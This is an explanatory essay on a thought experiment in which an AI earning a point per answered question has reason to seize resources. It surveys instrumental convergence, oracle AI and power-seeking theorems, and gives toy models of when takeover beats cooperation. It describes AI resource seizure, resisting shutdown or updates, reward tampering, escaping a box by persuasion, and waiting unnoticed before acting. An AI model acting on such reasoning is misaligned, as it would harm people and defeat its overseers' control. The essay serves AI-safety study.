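# Could a reward of one point per answered question lead a capable AI system to seize resources?

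## What is the thought experiment, and what is a utility function?

The point-per-answer objective is a thought experiment in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could cause harm and how people might prevent it. In it, a machine gets one point for each question it answers, with no upper limit, and nothing else counts. The machine is far better than its makers at predicting events, planning and finding ways around obstacles. The conclusion is that such a machine would have reason to take computing power, money or control that nobody authorised it to have, because each of these could raise its score. The task is deliberately an ordinary one that people give to software every day, and nobody in the thought experiment wants any harm.

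The utility function counts answered questions and nothing else. Suppose that in one possible future the machine answers a million questions and the world carries on as usual, while in another it answers a million and one but wrecks a continent's electricity supply in the process. The second future scores one point higher because the function includes no penalty for the damage. The score also doesn't depend on how hard a question was, who asked it, or whether the answer did anyone any good.

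### Utility functions and gambles

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, so that we can rank outcomes and compare gambles between them. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe choice in general, and the outcomes can be anything, such as meals, careers or whole futures of the world. In the thought experiment, the utility of a future is the number of questions the machine answers in it.

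The numbers matter most when an agent cannot be sure what its action will lead to. The usual method is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the action × utility of the outcome)

Suppose the machine can choose between 10 points for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of 100 points and an 80% chance of none. The sure option has an expected utility of 10, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20. A maximiser is a system that picks the available action with the highest expected utility, so it takes the gamble, even though it will probably get nothing. If the chance of winning were 5%, the gamble would have an expected utility of only 5, and the same system would take the sure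 10.

Many people would choose a sure $10,000 over a 20% chance of $100,000, and they would not be making a mistake, because money is not the same as utility. For most people, the first $10,000 does more good than the tenth $10,000, and a utility function can reflect this. If someone's utility is the square root of the sum won (in thousands of dollars), the sure prize has a utility of about 3.2 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the sure prize is better. Under the point-per-answer objective, the points themselves are the utility, and the millionth is worth exactly as much as the first. A person who has won enough may stop taking risks for more, but the system never reaches a total that gives it this reason to stop.

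Maximising expected utility has a mathematical justification. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out a short list of consistency conditions for choices between gambles. In 1947, in the second edition of their book, they proved that anyone who meets these conditions will choose as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One condition is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under the theorem, the utility function can depend on anything, including the number of questions answered or human welfare.

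### A goal, a training score and a description

A utility function ranks outcomes, and a maximiser uses it to make choices, whereas a reward is a number that a training process gives a system to adjust its behaviour. What the system pursues after training, if anything, is a separate question. A developer who gives a language model one point for every correct answer has therefore not programmed it to maximise the number of correct answers. According to *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, teaching a system to be safe through rewards is much easier than specifying a utility function with the same effect, but the result is much harder to check because nobody can be sure what the system has internalised from its rewards.

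An observer can also speak of goals more loosely, ascribing a utility function to something because its behaviour fits one. Lucius Bushnaq, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that one can technically write down a utility function even for a rock, though it would be ludicrously large. On his account the description is useful when it is short and predicts what the thing will do next, and the less coherent a system is, the longer the function needed to model it. He adds that the theorems of decision theory do not require an agent's preferences to be explicit in the algorithm it runs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, shows only that an agent meeting its axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

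The thought experiment goes beyond a description of this kind by assuming that the machine chooses one plan over another because it has a higher expected count of answers. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) similarly says that motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision-making for the agent to "have" them. The thought experiment assumes this integration, so it cannot show whether any method of building AI would produce it.

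### Can something so capable have so small a goal?

The argument depends on a claim that Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a system could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal sought for its own sake. The name comes from geometry, because the thesis treats intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, where a position on one does not fix the position on the other. Bostrom's examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to compute digits of pi for ever, or to maximise the number of paperclips. A common first reaction is that a machine clever enough to outwit its makers would also see that counting answers is pointless, and if that is true, the argument fails.

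Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which makes the thesis easier to accept. This skill helps a system reach its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. The thesis is compatible with the view that a truly rational being would also grasp which goals are worth having. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is wholly indifferent to pain that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and excellent planning is what would make a machine powerful. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, a system might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still plan very well.

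Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) conclude in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an AI with human-level or greater general ability would use its intelligence to achieve its goal, and would not decide that the goal was silly. Designers would have to give the system good goals, because it would not develop them just by getting smarter.

This argument is conceptual and supports only a claim about what is possible. Bostrom notes that a very simple system may not have the memory to hold complicated motives, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal would be easy in practice. The thesis counters one objection to the thought experiment, that a highly intelligent system would outgrow a petty aim, but it gives no estimate of how often capable systems would have petty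 aims. On that point, Bostrom remarks only briefly that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values, and this applies more to hand-written goals than to trained ones.

The argument also depends on the idea of an instrumental goal, which is a goal pursued because it helps achieve another. For example, a student who wants to be a doctor may work to pass chemistry even if she hates it. The machine in the thought experiment gets no points for owning computers or controlling anything, so it would seek these only as a way to earn more points. Bostrom's companion claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources.

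### Where the example comes from

The oldest well-known version gives the AI a single question to answer. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI Laboratory, suggested that an AI tasked with settling the Riemann hypothesis might take over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was then among the most famous open problems in mathematics (an AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026). Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig reported Minsky's suggestion in the 2003 edition of their standard AI textbook. All the harm in the story comes from the AI using the planet's matter as a means to one proof.

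The paperclip maximiser appeared in the same year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, mentioned it in a mailing-list post in March 2003, and Bostrom used it in a paper on the ethics of advanced AI. In the thought experiment, an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Given enough power, it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips or machines for making them. Here matter is both the means and the product, and no number of paperclips completes the job. Bostrom has said that he does not expect this exact scenario to happen. He meant it to show the danger of building superintelligent machines without knowing how to make them safe.

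Among the ways a naive question-answering AI could go wrong, *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) briefly mentions a universe "tiled with tiny users asking tiny questions", all getting quick replies that take almost no resources to produce. Unlike the earlier examples, this one shows that an AI could run short of questions as well as computing power. An AI that maximizes only the number of answered questions therefore has reason to create people to ask them, or the smallest things, needing the fewest resources, that still count as people asking. The same essay describes an AI meant to produce happiness that builds masses of tiny agents with their happiness counters set to large numbers. In both examples, the AI produces the simplest thing that fits the definition instead of what its designers had in mind.

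The point-per-answer objective combines the intellectual task and the drive to acquire computers from Minsky's example, the total that can always be higher from the paperclip maximiser, and the harmless-looking task of answering questions from Yudkowsky's aside.

### Oracles, and why they looked safe

The job of answering questions looked harmless because many people had proposed it as the safe option. An oracle is an AI system meant to act on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on a discussion site where much of this debate took place, says that Bostrom first suggested the name. EA Forum's *Oracle AI* says he was "apparently" the first to propose the idea itself. The idea may not have a single inventor, since Yudkowsky was already complaining in 2008 that people reinvented it every now and then. The fullest early treatment is *Thinking inside the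 box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, which examines ways of controlling an oracle and finds considerable difficulties even with such a narrow design.

An oracle is appealing partly because it has no robot arms or factory, only a channel for text. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* counts the lack of a manufacturing base as a definite gain in safety, since it rules out many means of escape. The paper's more interesting reason is that people could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an AI that acts in the world to hold their own values, but they would all describe a safe oracle in much the same way, as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. That specification is far shorter than a full set of human values, and so presumably easier to get right.

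The weak point is the person reading the AI's answers. Yudkowsky tested this by playing a boxed AI in conversation with volunteers, who stood to win $10 if they refused to let him out. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five games. Five games between people who knew they were playing can't show what a machine would do, but they make it hard to consider a text channel a secure barrier. The paper concludes that oracles are not safe but are still safer than AI systems free to act.

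Many people also thought that an oracle would just answer questions and would not need goals. Yudkowsky replies that answering well requires selection, because the system has to find the few correct outputs among all the possible ones and decide what to look up, which methods to try and where to spend its effort. A person who glances at a watch and says "7:30" feels no striving, but only because the striving happened earlier, when they learned to read a clock and bought the watch. This is a persuasive argument that answering requires selection, but it gives less support to the thought experiment. A chess program searches hard for a good move and has no preference about how many games it will play next year. A further premise is needed to get from "this system must search well for an answer" to "this system wants there to be more answers".

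That gap is a reason to keep the word "oracle" separate from the point-per-answer objective. "Oracle" describes how a system may affect the world, while the objective describes what the system aims for. An oracle might aim for accuracy on the current question or for a high lifetime total of points, or it might have nothing one could usefully call an aim. The thought experiment is about an oracle that aims for a high lifetime total.

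### What people disagree about

People dispute whether the reasoning is valid, whether anyone would build such a system, and how capable it would have to be. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discuss all three questions in an exchange published after a phone call and six weeks of emails. Holden Karnofsky was then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, was worried about AI.

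Karnofsky sketched a program that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes against what the user wants and displays the best action on a screen. He compared it to Google Maps, which finds a route but does not drive the car. The program has a utility function and picks the action that scores highest, but it only reports the result, and Karnofsky saw nothing in it that would make it acquire more hardware. Tallinn thought the prediction step was the problem, because a system powerful enough to predict that well might, without some guarantee against it, turn the planet into "computronium" (matter rearranged for computing) to produce or check an answer.

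They disagreed just as much about what people would build. Karnofsky expected developers to keep such a system as an adviser, because advice is useful and letting it act on its own is frightening. Tallinn answered that a trivial outer program would turn the adviser into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next step and carrying that step out. He put the chance below 10%, and probably below 1%, that the first general AI would be an adviser of Karnofsky's kind, free of side effects and never used to make another sort of AI. Karnofsky thought something close to this was likely if general AI came suddenly. Both views were guesses. Karnofsky attributed most of the disagreement to differing intuitions. Tallinn saw little value in that explanation and pointed to their one concrete disagreement, which was how probable the adviser was.

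Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about capability. Karnofsky thought a system might be able to design superweapons and cure diseases but not to improve its own method of prediction, which in humans had evolved over millions of years of trial and error. Tallinn suspected that any such system either was safe only because it was much worse than people at something important, such as programming or predicting human behaviour, or looked safe because its users had so far asked it only about narrow subjects.

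## Why would a system that only answers questions need more resources?

Tallinn's worry, that a system built to give answers might take resources for itself, has a short argument behind it. For a machine with the point-per-answer objective, it runs as follows:

1. The machine ranks possible futures by how many questions it answers in them, and it chooses its actions by that ranking.
2. It can foresee how its actions would change the count.
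3. More resources would raise the count.
4. Nothing else in the objective weighs against taking them.
5. Therefore the machine has a reason to take them.

A reason, in this sense, is something that counts in favour of an action, though other reasons can outweigh it. Rain is a reason to stay indoors, for example, but people still go out in it to get to work.

The ranking and the lack of any counterweight are features of the goal that anyone can check by reading the objective, but foresight is a feature of the system. A pocket calculator with the same objective printed on its case would take nothing, because it can't predict that stealing a server would raise its count. The opening premise is also partly about the system, since the ranking has to steer the system's choices and not merely describe them.

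Whether more resources would help depends mostly on the surrounding world. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out a similar argument about badly specified goals in general, without taking a side on its conclusion. The argument's step about resources relies on the fact that an agent can modify or dismantle almost anything around it. This isn't true in some artificial worlds, such as a virtual conference venue, where an agent would gain nothing by trying to take the parts of the venue apart because they are inert.

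### Omohundro's chess robot and Bostrom's thesis

The general argument is older than the question-answering version. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom accepts the idea but dislikes the word, because it suggests a felt urge. Most adults, for example, have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and calls these tendencies unintended instrumental actions rather than drives or goals.

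Omohundro's main example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), its utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. The function gives no negative weight to theft or murder. A reward of one point per answered question has the same structure, because it rewards a higher count and doesn't penalize harmful ways of reaching it.

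Bostrom generalised the point in his instrumental convergence thesis. He argues that, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any goal, so even a superintelligence with no rivals to impress would have reason to acquire more than the computers it needs to run its own mind. An agent that only wanted more digits of pi could use extra matter and energy to run faster and for longer, keep backups and build defences.

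*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) describes people standing up at Omohundro's lectures on this argument, "red in the face", to shout that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others objected that the argument applied only to evolved systems, or only to emotional ones. The premises above mention neither evolution nor emotion, so those two objections fail. The objection about economics is stronger, because the argument does assume a system that chooses by expected value, as the rational agents of economic theory do.

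*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim for systems that do choose in this way. It represents an agent's situation as the set of gambles the agent can bring about, where each gamble assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. If an all-purpose resource, such as money, energy or computing power, enlarges this set in every direction, the agent can take the best gamble it could reach without the resource and shift a little probability from an outcome it ranks lower to one it ranks higher. This raises its expected utility, so any maximiser that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will want the resource and will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

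The proof depends on the supposition about enlargement, and Tarsney says that applying it to real resources takes "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices close some options as they open others. A company that spends its whole budget on servers gains computing power but can no longer hire anyone.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow doubts that the thesis holds as widely as Bostrom supposed. He imagines an agent with randomly selected desires and asks which choices it would tend to make. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but no general tendency to acquire resources. This would be a serious problem for an argument about unknown goals, but it matters much less here, because we know the machine's goal and need only claim that resources such as computers would help it answer more questions.

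### Four routes from answers to resources

A rough formula shows where the resources would go:

answers = running time × the smaller of (questions arriving per second, questions the machine can answer per second)

The system can raise its score by answering faster, getting more questions or running for longer. If the score is a number stored somewhere, the system can also raise it by changing the number.

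**Computing power.** A machine that earns one point per answer would gain from more processors even if every question were easy, because twice as many processors can answer twice as many easy questions at once. A hard question earns no more than an easy one, although people usually imagine the machine needing computers for hard questions, as in Minsky's story about the Riemann hypothesis. In the time it takes to solve a problem that needs a day of computing, the machine could answer 86,400 questions that need a second each, so if it can choose, it will leave the hard problem until last. Hard questions become important if the easy ones run out or if the machine has to take questions in order. A day-long problem at the front of the queue then takes up time in which the machine could have earned 86,400 points, and enough extra hardware to solve it in an hour would recover 82,800 of them.

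Hibbard's chess machine is different because its goal is to play as well as possible. He imagines it dismantling infrastructure and even human bodies to enlarge its circuits, since a bigger machine can always search a little further. *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?*, an online discussion in which the Future of Humanity Institute asked for ideas, raised a similar worry. One participant wondered whether even "what is 1+1?" might lead an oracle to search for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, using as many resources as it could get. Another replied that a reasonable oracle would settle for a good answer in a reasonable time. The second participant is right about a machine that only counts answers, because checking 1+1 again adds no points and delays the next one. Endless checking would make sense only if the score depended on how certain the answer is.

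**A larger supply of questions.** Suppose that eight billion people each ask ten questions a day. That is 80 billion questions, or about 926,000 a second. If the machine can answer two million a second, more than half of its capacity is idle, and new computers would add nothing to its score. To score more, it needs more questions, so it could advertise, pay people by the question or write software that asks questions automatically. With enough power, this leads to the "tiny users" in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Omohundro's robot would have a similar shortage, since it scores only by beating good players and there are few of them.

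The shortage of questions disappears if questions that the machine asks itself also count, but computing power then becomes scarce again. A participant in the same online discussion imagined an oracle asking itself the simplest possible question and answering it forever. A program that endlessly asks and answers "what is 1+1?" will get through twice as many rounds on twice as many chips.

**Protection from being switched off.** A system that answers a million questions a second would lose 86.4 billion points for each day it was switched off. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future has an instrumental reason to stay around, even without a survival instinct, because it can then do more to achieve the goal. Omohundro's chess robot would also resist an owner who wanted it to play draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. The question-answering system would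 have the same reason to resist an update that made it decline some questions.

A system needs resources to protect itself. Omohundro expects such systems to store their data redundantly, spread it over different places and harden themselves against damage, which takes machines, sites and money. How the system protects its score depends on whether "it" in "the questions it answers" includes copies. If answers from copies count, the system can make many copies, so that losing any one matters little. If only the original's answers count, copies are useful mainly as guards and helpers.

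**Control of whatever registers an answer.** Thought experiments often treat the utility function as if it existed "somewhere outside of the universe", as Kovarik and colleagues put it, but in a real machine the score may be a number in memory. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) pointed out that a chess robot told to make its register of wins as large as possible can increase the register without playing chess. His solution was to define the utility function by what people want to happen in the world.

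Giving a machine the goal of answering questions, rather than raising a stored number, works against this particular trick because a false total does nothing to achieve that goal. A machine whose goal is to raise the stored number will write in the largest value it can. An ordinary 64-bit register holds at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the machine would then have reason to seek a bigger register and protection against anyone who might reset it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the equivalent problem for a system that seeks reward itself, which may have an incentive to alter the computer program that calculates its reward, or that program's output.

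### What each wording invites

A designer would have to choose whether to reward answers or a stored number, and also settle what "one point per answered question" doesn't specify: what counts as an answer, who may ask, and whether the answer has to be right. Each of these choices changes the easiest way to score, and therefore which resources are worth taking.

| What earns the score | What it invites | What resources would add |
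|---|---|---|
| Answers given | Trivial or false answers, sent as fast as possible | More processors and more channels to send answers through |
| Correct answers | Easy questions, and control of the judge | A stock of easy questions, and access to the people or programs that mark them |
| Answers to questions asked by humans | Pressure on humans to ask | Money, advertising and power over how people spend their time |
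| The probability that this answer is right | Making the world fit the answer | Endless checking, and power over the event in question |

Requiring correct answers removes the incentive to send out nonsense, but someone or something has to decide which answers are correct. If a panel of experts decides, the system can earn points by persuading, bribing or replacing them. Requiring that humans ask the questions rules out automatic loops, but a question still counts if the system forces someone to ask it, for example by locking them in until they do.

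A participant in a 2012 forum discussion found a problem with the last wording, which looks the safest because it concerns one answer and the score can't exceed one. Suppose an oracle is asked to predict a person's medical condition, and its prediction is 90% reliable from the data it is given. If the oracle could escape and kill the person, it could answer "dead" and be certain of being right. The objective favours the killing because it ranks 100% above 90%, even though the oracle has no goal of harming the patient or answering a second question.

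Others in the discussion objected that an oracle that only sends text can't do any of this. A route planner, for example, can't shorten a journey by building a new road. This is a good objection as long as people use the answer only to choose between existing roads. It is weaker when they ask for the design of a circuit or a robot and then build it, because what they build may do things they didn't foresee.

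Even an honest forecast can affect what it describes. Suppose depositors trust an oracle's forecasts about their bank. If it predicts failure, they will withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail, but if it predicts survival, they will leave their money there and the bank will survive. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) treats this as a plausible way for hidden goals to emerge, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict. For example, a failed bank is easier to predict than a struggling one. The paper's remedy is to have the oracle report a set of values, so that it never has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts.

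### Does an oracle need goals in order to think?

So far the argument has assumed that the machine has one of these objectives. Yudkowsky's essay claims that an oracle "needs goals in order to decide how to think", which would make some such goal unavoidable. On his account, the goal of answering questions must lead the oracle to subgoals, such as improving its own code and acquiring information it lacks. Both take resources, so resources would be useful even to an oracle with a single question to answer.

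Answering well takes a directed search, but the search may be confined to the oracle's own calculations. A system can decide what to calculate next without considering any action in the outside world. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay on a Utrecht University website, makes this objection to Omohundro. It argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of options its designers gave it. A chess program searches through legal moves, and stealing a computer isn't a legal move, so extra processing power would never lead it to steal one. The essay then raises the counterargument that some algorithms have a much wider set of options.

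An oracle that can answer questions about anything is a harder case than a chess program, because to forecast what will happen to a bank, it needs some representation of money, people and computers, and perhaps of itself. But a system can represent servers without having "take the servers" among its options, just as a weather model can represent storms without choosing between them. To plan, a system has to predict which futures are likely, rank them, and look for actions that lead to the better ones. Somebody has to build the extra machinery for those last two steps, or training has to produce it.

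Some researchers hope to keep that machinery out. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a pure predictor whose training never depends on the consequences of its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which made an earlier case for the same approach, accepts that even an oracle can be viewed as an agent, because its answers affect the world. It adds that this influence would be worrying if the oracle had goals about the world. To support his claim, Yudkowsky would have to show that the oracle has such goals.

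His claim is stronger the more of its own research the oracle does. An oracle with fixed data only has to choose between calculations. If it also runs experiments, buys data or rewrites its own code, it is already choosing between actions in the world, and some of these could bring in more computing power. Even then, its goal might be to answer only the current question, so the claim doesn't show that an oracle would have the objective of earning a point per answer.

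### How strong is the reason?

If a machine has the objective and all four premises are true, it has a reason to take resources, but it may not act on that reason. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes writers on this subject for moving too quickly from the claim that something would be useful to the claim that agents would pursue it. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that it takes a further step to show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

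The point-per-answer machine's objective includes none of Thorstad's scruples. This makes the thought experiment stronger than a general argument about AI systems, whose goals might include some concern for people. But the machine could still lose points by breaking into a data centre. The attempt would take time and computing power that it could have used to answer questions, and if the break-in failed, the owners might switch the machine off for good. Bostrom similarly says that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire more resources if they lack easy ways to do so or have equally powerful competitors.

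The machine may also have a better way to get the same servers than stealing them. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft and murder as ways to obtain what others own, and an objective that counts only answers doesn't inherently favor any of these methods. If the operators would approve a request for a thousand more processors, asking is quick and carries little risk. Theft becomes attractive when they would refuse, or when the machine could take far more than they would give it. Even then, the choice depends on how likely the theft is to succeed and how many answers the machine would lose if the theft failed.

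## When would seizing resources earn more points than simply answering?

Whether seizing resources earns more points than answering questions depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed and how many points the system would gain or lose by trying. A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how these factors determine the choice, but it doesn't estimate anything about a real system.

Suppose the machine earns *a* points a day in ordinary operation, and each night there is a chance *h* that its operators switch it off for good. The machine may also care less about later points than earlier ones. A discount rate, *d*, represents this: a point tomorrow is worth 1/(1 + d) of a point today, a point the day after is worth 1/(1 + d)², and so on. If d is zero, a point counts the same whenever it comes. To value ordinary operation, we take the points for each future day, weight them by the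 discount and by the chance that the machine is still running, and add them all up. If each day's points arrive at the end of the day, the sum is:

value of ordinary operation = a / (h + d)

Without discounting this is a/h, which is the daily score multiplied by the number of days the machine can expect to run.

After a successful seizure, the machine earns *b* points a day and has a nightly chance *k* of shutdown, so its future is worth b/(k + d). After a failed one, the operators switch it off at once and it earns nothing more. If *p* is the chance of success, seizing resources has the higher expected score when:

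p > (a / b) × (k + d) / (h + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is lower when seizing resources would add more to the daily score or make shutdown less likely.

### A one-in-a-billion chance

Suppose the system answers a million questions a day, faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of shutdown each night, and doesn't discount future points. It can expect to run for 1,000 days and earn a billion points. A successful seizure would let it answer a trillion questions a day and cut the nightly risk to one in a million. It could then expect to run for a million days, or about 2,700 years, and earn 10¹⁸ points. The break-even probability of success is therefore 10⁹/10¹⁸, or one in a billion.

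Nobody could measure a chance that small. In practice, the machine would try unless it was all but certain to fail.

Less extreme assumptions make the break-even probability much higher. If the seizure only doubled the daily score and left the risk of shutdown unchanged, the machine would need a better than even chance of success. The trillion is also more than people would ask. If only human questions count, and people ask the 80 billion a day supposed earlier, the break-even probability is one in 80 million. The low threshold depends on the huge gap between what the machine has and what it could take, so any reason to doubt the gap is a reason to doubt the threshold.

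### Patience

Now suppose the machine discounts at 10% a day (d = 0.1) and the seizure takes a year, during which it answers nothing. Ordinary operation is worth about 9.9 million points. A successful seizure would still bring a trillion points a day, but a point a year away is worth less than a quadrillionth of a point today. The whole future after the seizure is therefore worth about 0.008 of a point, so the seizure would not be worthwhile even if success were guaranteed.

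That example changes the discount rate and adds a delay, and the table shows each effect separately. The chance of failure includes any risk of shutdown during the year.

| Discount rate | Break-even probability, no delay | Break-even probability, one year without points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |
| 5% a year | About 1 in 8 million | About 1 in 8 million |
| 10% a day | About 1 in a million | None: certain success would not pay |

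A delay makes no difference to a machine that values a point next year as much as one today. If the machine discounts future points but the gains come without delay, it loses most of the benefit of a longer life but still gains from answering a million times as many questions a day. Simply answering earns more only when the discount is steep and the gains from seizing resources are slow to arrive.

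The discount has to be very steep to prevent a seizure. Economists often use rates of a few per cent a year, but the table's middle row shows that 5% a year would barely restrain this machine. To rule out a seizure that took a year and was certain to work, the rate would have to be about 3.9% a day. At that rate, a point a year from now would be worth a millionth of a point today.

The point-per-answer objective values later answers as much as earlier ones and sets no limit on the total score. A large enough number of points in the distant future can therefore outweigh almost any chance of losing everything. Adding a discount, a cap on the score or a short episode would make it a different objective.

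The closest published model is in Saklakov (2026), *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. An AI either works under human control, with some chance of shutdown at each step, or accepts a one-time loss to remove that risk permanently. Its reward per step stays the same, so it gains only safety. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and each step's reward is worth 99% of the one before, staying under control is worth about 50 steps of reward. Taking over is worth 99 steps minus the one-time loss, so the AI does better by taking over if that loss is less than about 49 steps of reward. Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. If it could fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI would need about a 51% chance of success even if the attempt involved no loss. An AI that would gain a millionfold rise in output as well as safety would have a much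 stronger motive to take over.

Saklakov also argues that an AI in this position should take over immediately or never, because waiting changes nothing except the risk of shutdown. This wouldn't hold if the machine's chance of success were growing. In the toy model without discounting, the machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing its opportunity each night, so waiting is worthwhile as long as its chance of success grows by more than about 0.1% of its current value each day. While it waited, it would go on answering questions, and its operators would see nothing unusual.

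The break-even probability also depends on the operators' choices. If they get nervous and raise the nightly chance of shutdown from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, without making a seizure any harder, it falls to 1 in 10 billion, because the machine then has fewer expected points to lose.

### Asking, buying and trading

Besides carrying on as before or stealing, the machine could ask its operators for more processors, or earn money and rent them. Suppose the operators would multiply its capacity by 1,000, with the same nightly risk of shutdown. It would answer a billion questions a day and expect a trillion points in total. A seizure would then need more than a one in a million chance of success to be the best option, up from one in a billion when the only alternative was ordinary operation. If the actual chance is one in ten million, a seizure has an expected score 100 times that of ordinary operation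 but only a tenth that of asking.

Lawful means earn more points than theft when the operators would grant a large share of what the machine could take, or when theft is very unlikely to work. They also suit an impatient machine. At a discount of 10% a day, a thousandfold increase that arrives after a week is worth about 500 times as much as ordinary operation, even if the machine earns nothing while it waits. But a lawful request does not rule out later theft, because a patient machine could accept the processors and then compare the two options again with more computing power.

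Shulman (2010) proposed an early version of this comparison in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*. He argued that the risk of AI aggression depends mainly on what the AI expects from cooperating, compared with what it expects from successful and failed aggression. People could lower the risk by building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, or by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what the AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning. The operators who offer more processors are narrowing that gap, but they can't close it if the machine can always use more.

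Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models trade and theft as a game. A superintelligent AI that cares only about paperclips needs zinc, which humans own. Its first choice is to steal the zinc without being punished, its second is to buy it, and its last is to steal it and be punished. If humans can credibly threaten to punish theft, for example with fines or limits on electricity and computing power, the AI trades.

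Thompson then removes the threat of punishment. If people can move to a rival AI, the local one limits what it takes to keep them from leaving. If they can't move, a patient AI still leaves them part of what they produce, because people with nothing left would produce less for it to take later. If the AI also has no long-term stake in people, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, which gives it a reason to pay in advance for goods that don't exist yet. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if the AI faces no credible punishment, people can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

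Patience therefore makes Thompson's AI more restrained, but it makes seizure more attractive in the break-even model. The difference is that Thompson's AI still needs people afterwards. It lives off what they produce, so ruining them would reduce its future income. In the break-even model, b stays at a trillion whatever happens to people. A question-answering machine wouldn't need people if its own questions counted. If only human questions counted, it would need people to stay alive and able to ask them, though it could still govern them as Thompson's "rational autocrat" would.

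### Do most goals favour power?

Instrumental convergence is a broader claim about agents with very different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it for simple mathematical worlds called Markov decision processes. In these worlds, an agent moves between states, and what happens next depends only on its current state and the move it chooses. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy chooses the moves that collect the most reward over time. The reward function in these theorems is a utility function representing the agent's goal, not a score used to train it.

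In their main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down, and it can't come back. The right room has two spots, and the agent can stay on either or walk between them. The left room also has two, but the agent can stay on only one; if it steps onto the other, it has to step straight back. Shutdown is a single state with no exit.

If a reward function makes going left better than going right, swapping the rewards in the left room with those in the right makes going right better, since the agent can do there everything it could do on the left. When going right is better to begin with, the same swap doesn't always make going left better, because the right room has a second spot where the agent can stay. So among all the ways to arrange a given set of rewards across the states, at least as many favour going right as going left. "Most reward functions"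 in the theorem refers to this count of arrangements, which doesn't measure how often engineers would choose each one.

A similar argument applies to shutdown when the agent maximizes its average reward over unlimited time. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the rearrangements. Turner and Tadepalli raised that minimum to three-quarters in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The fraction makes sense here because the agent can stay for ever in four places and only one of them is shutdown.

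Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could get from a state if its goal were random. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 1/2, because the agent gets only that one state's reward. Being in the right room scores 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. Avoiding shutdown counts as seeking power in this sense, even if the agent takes nothing from anyone.

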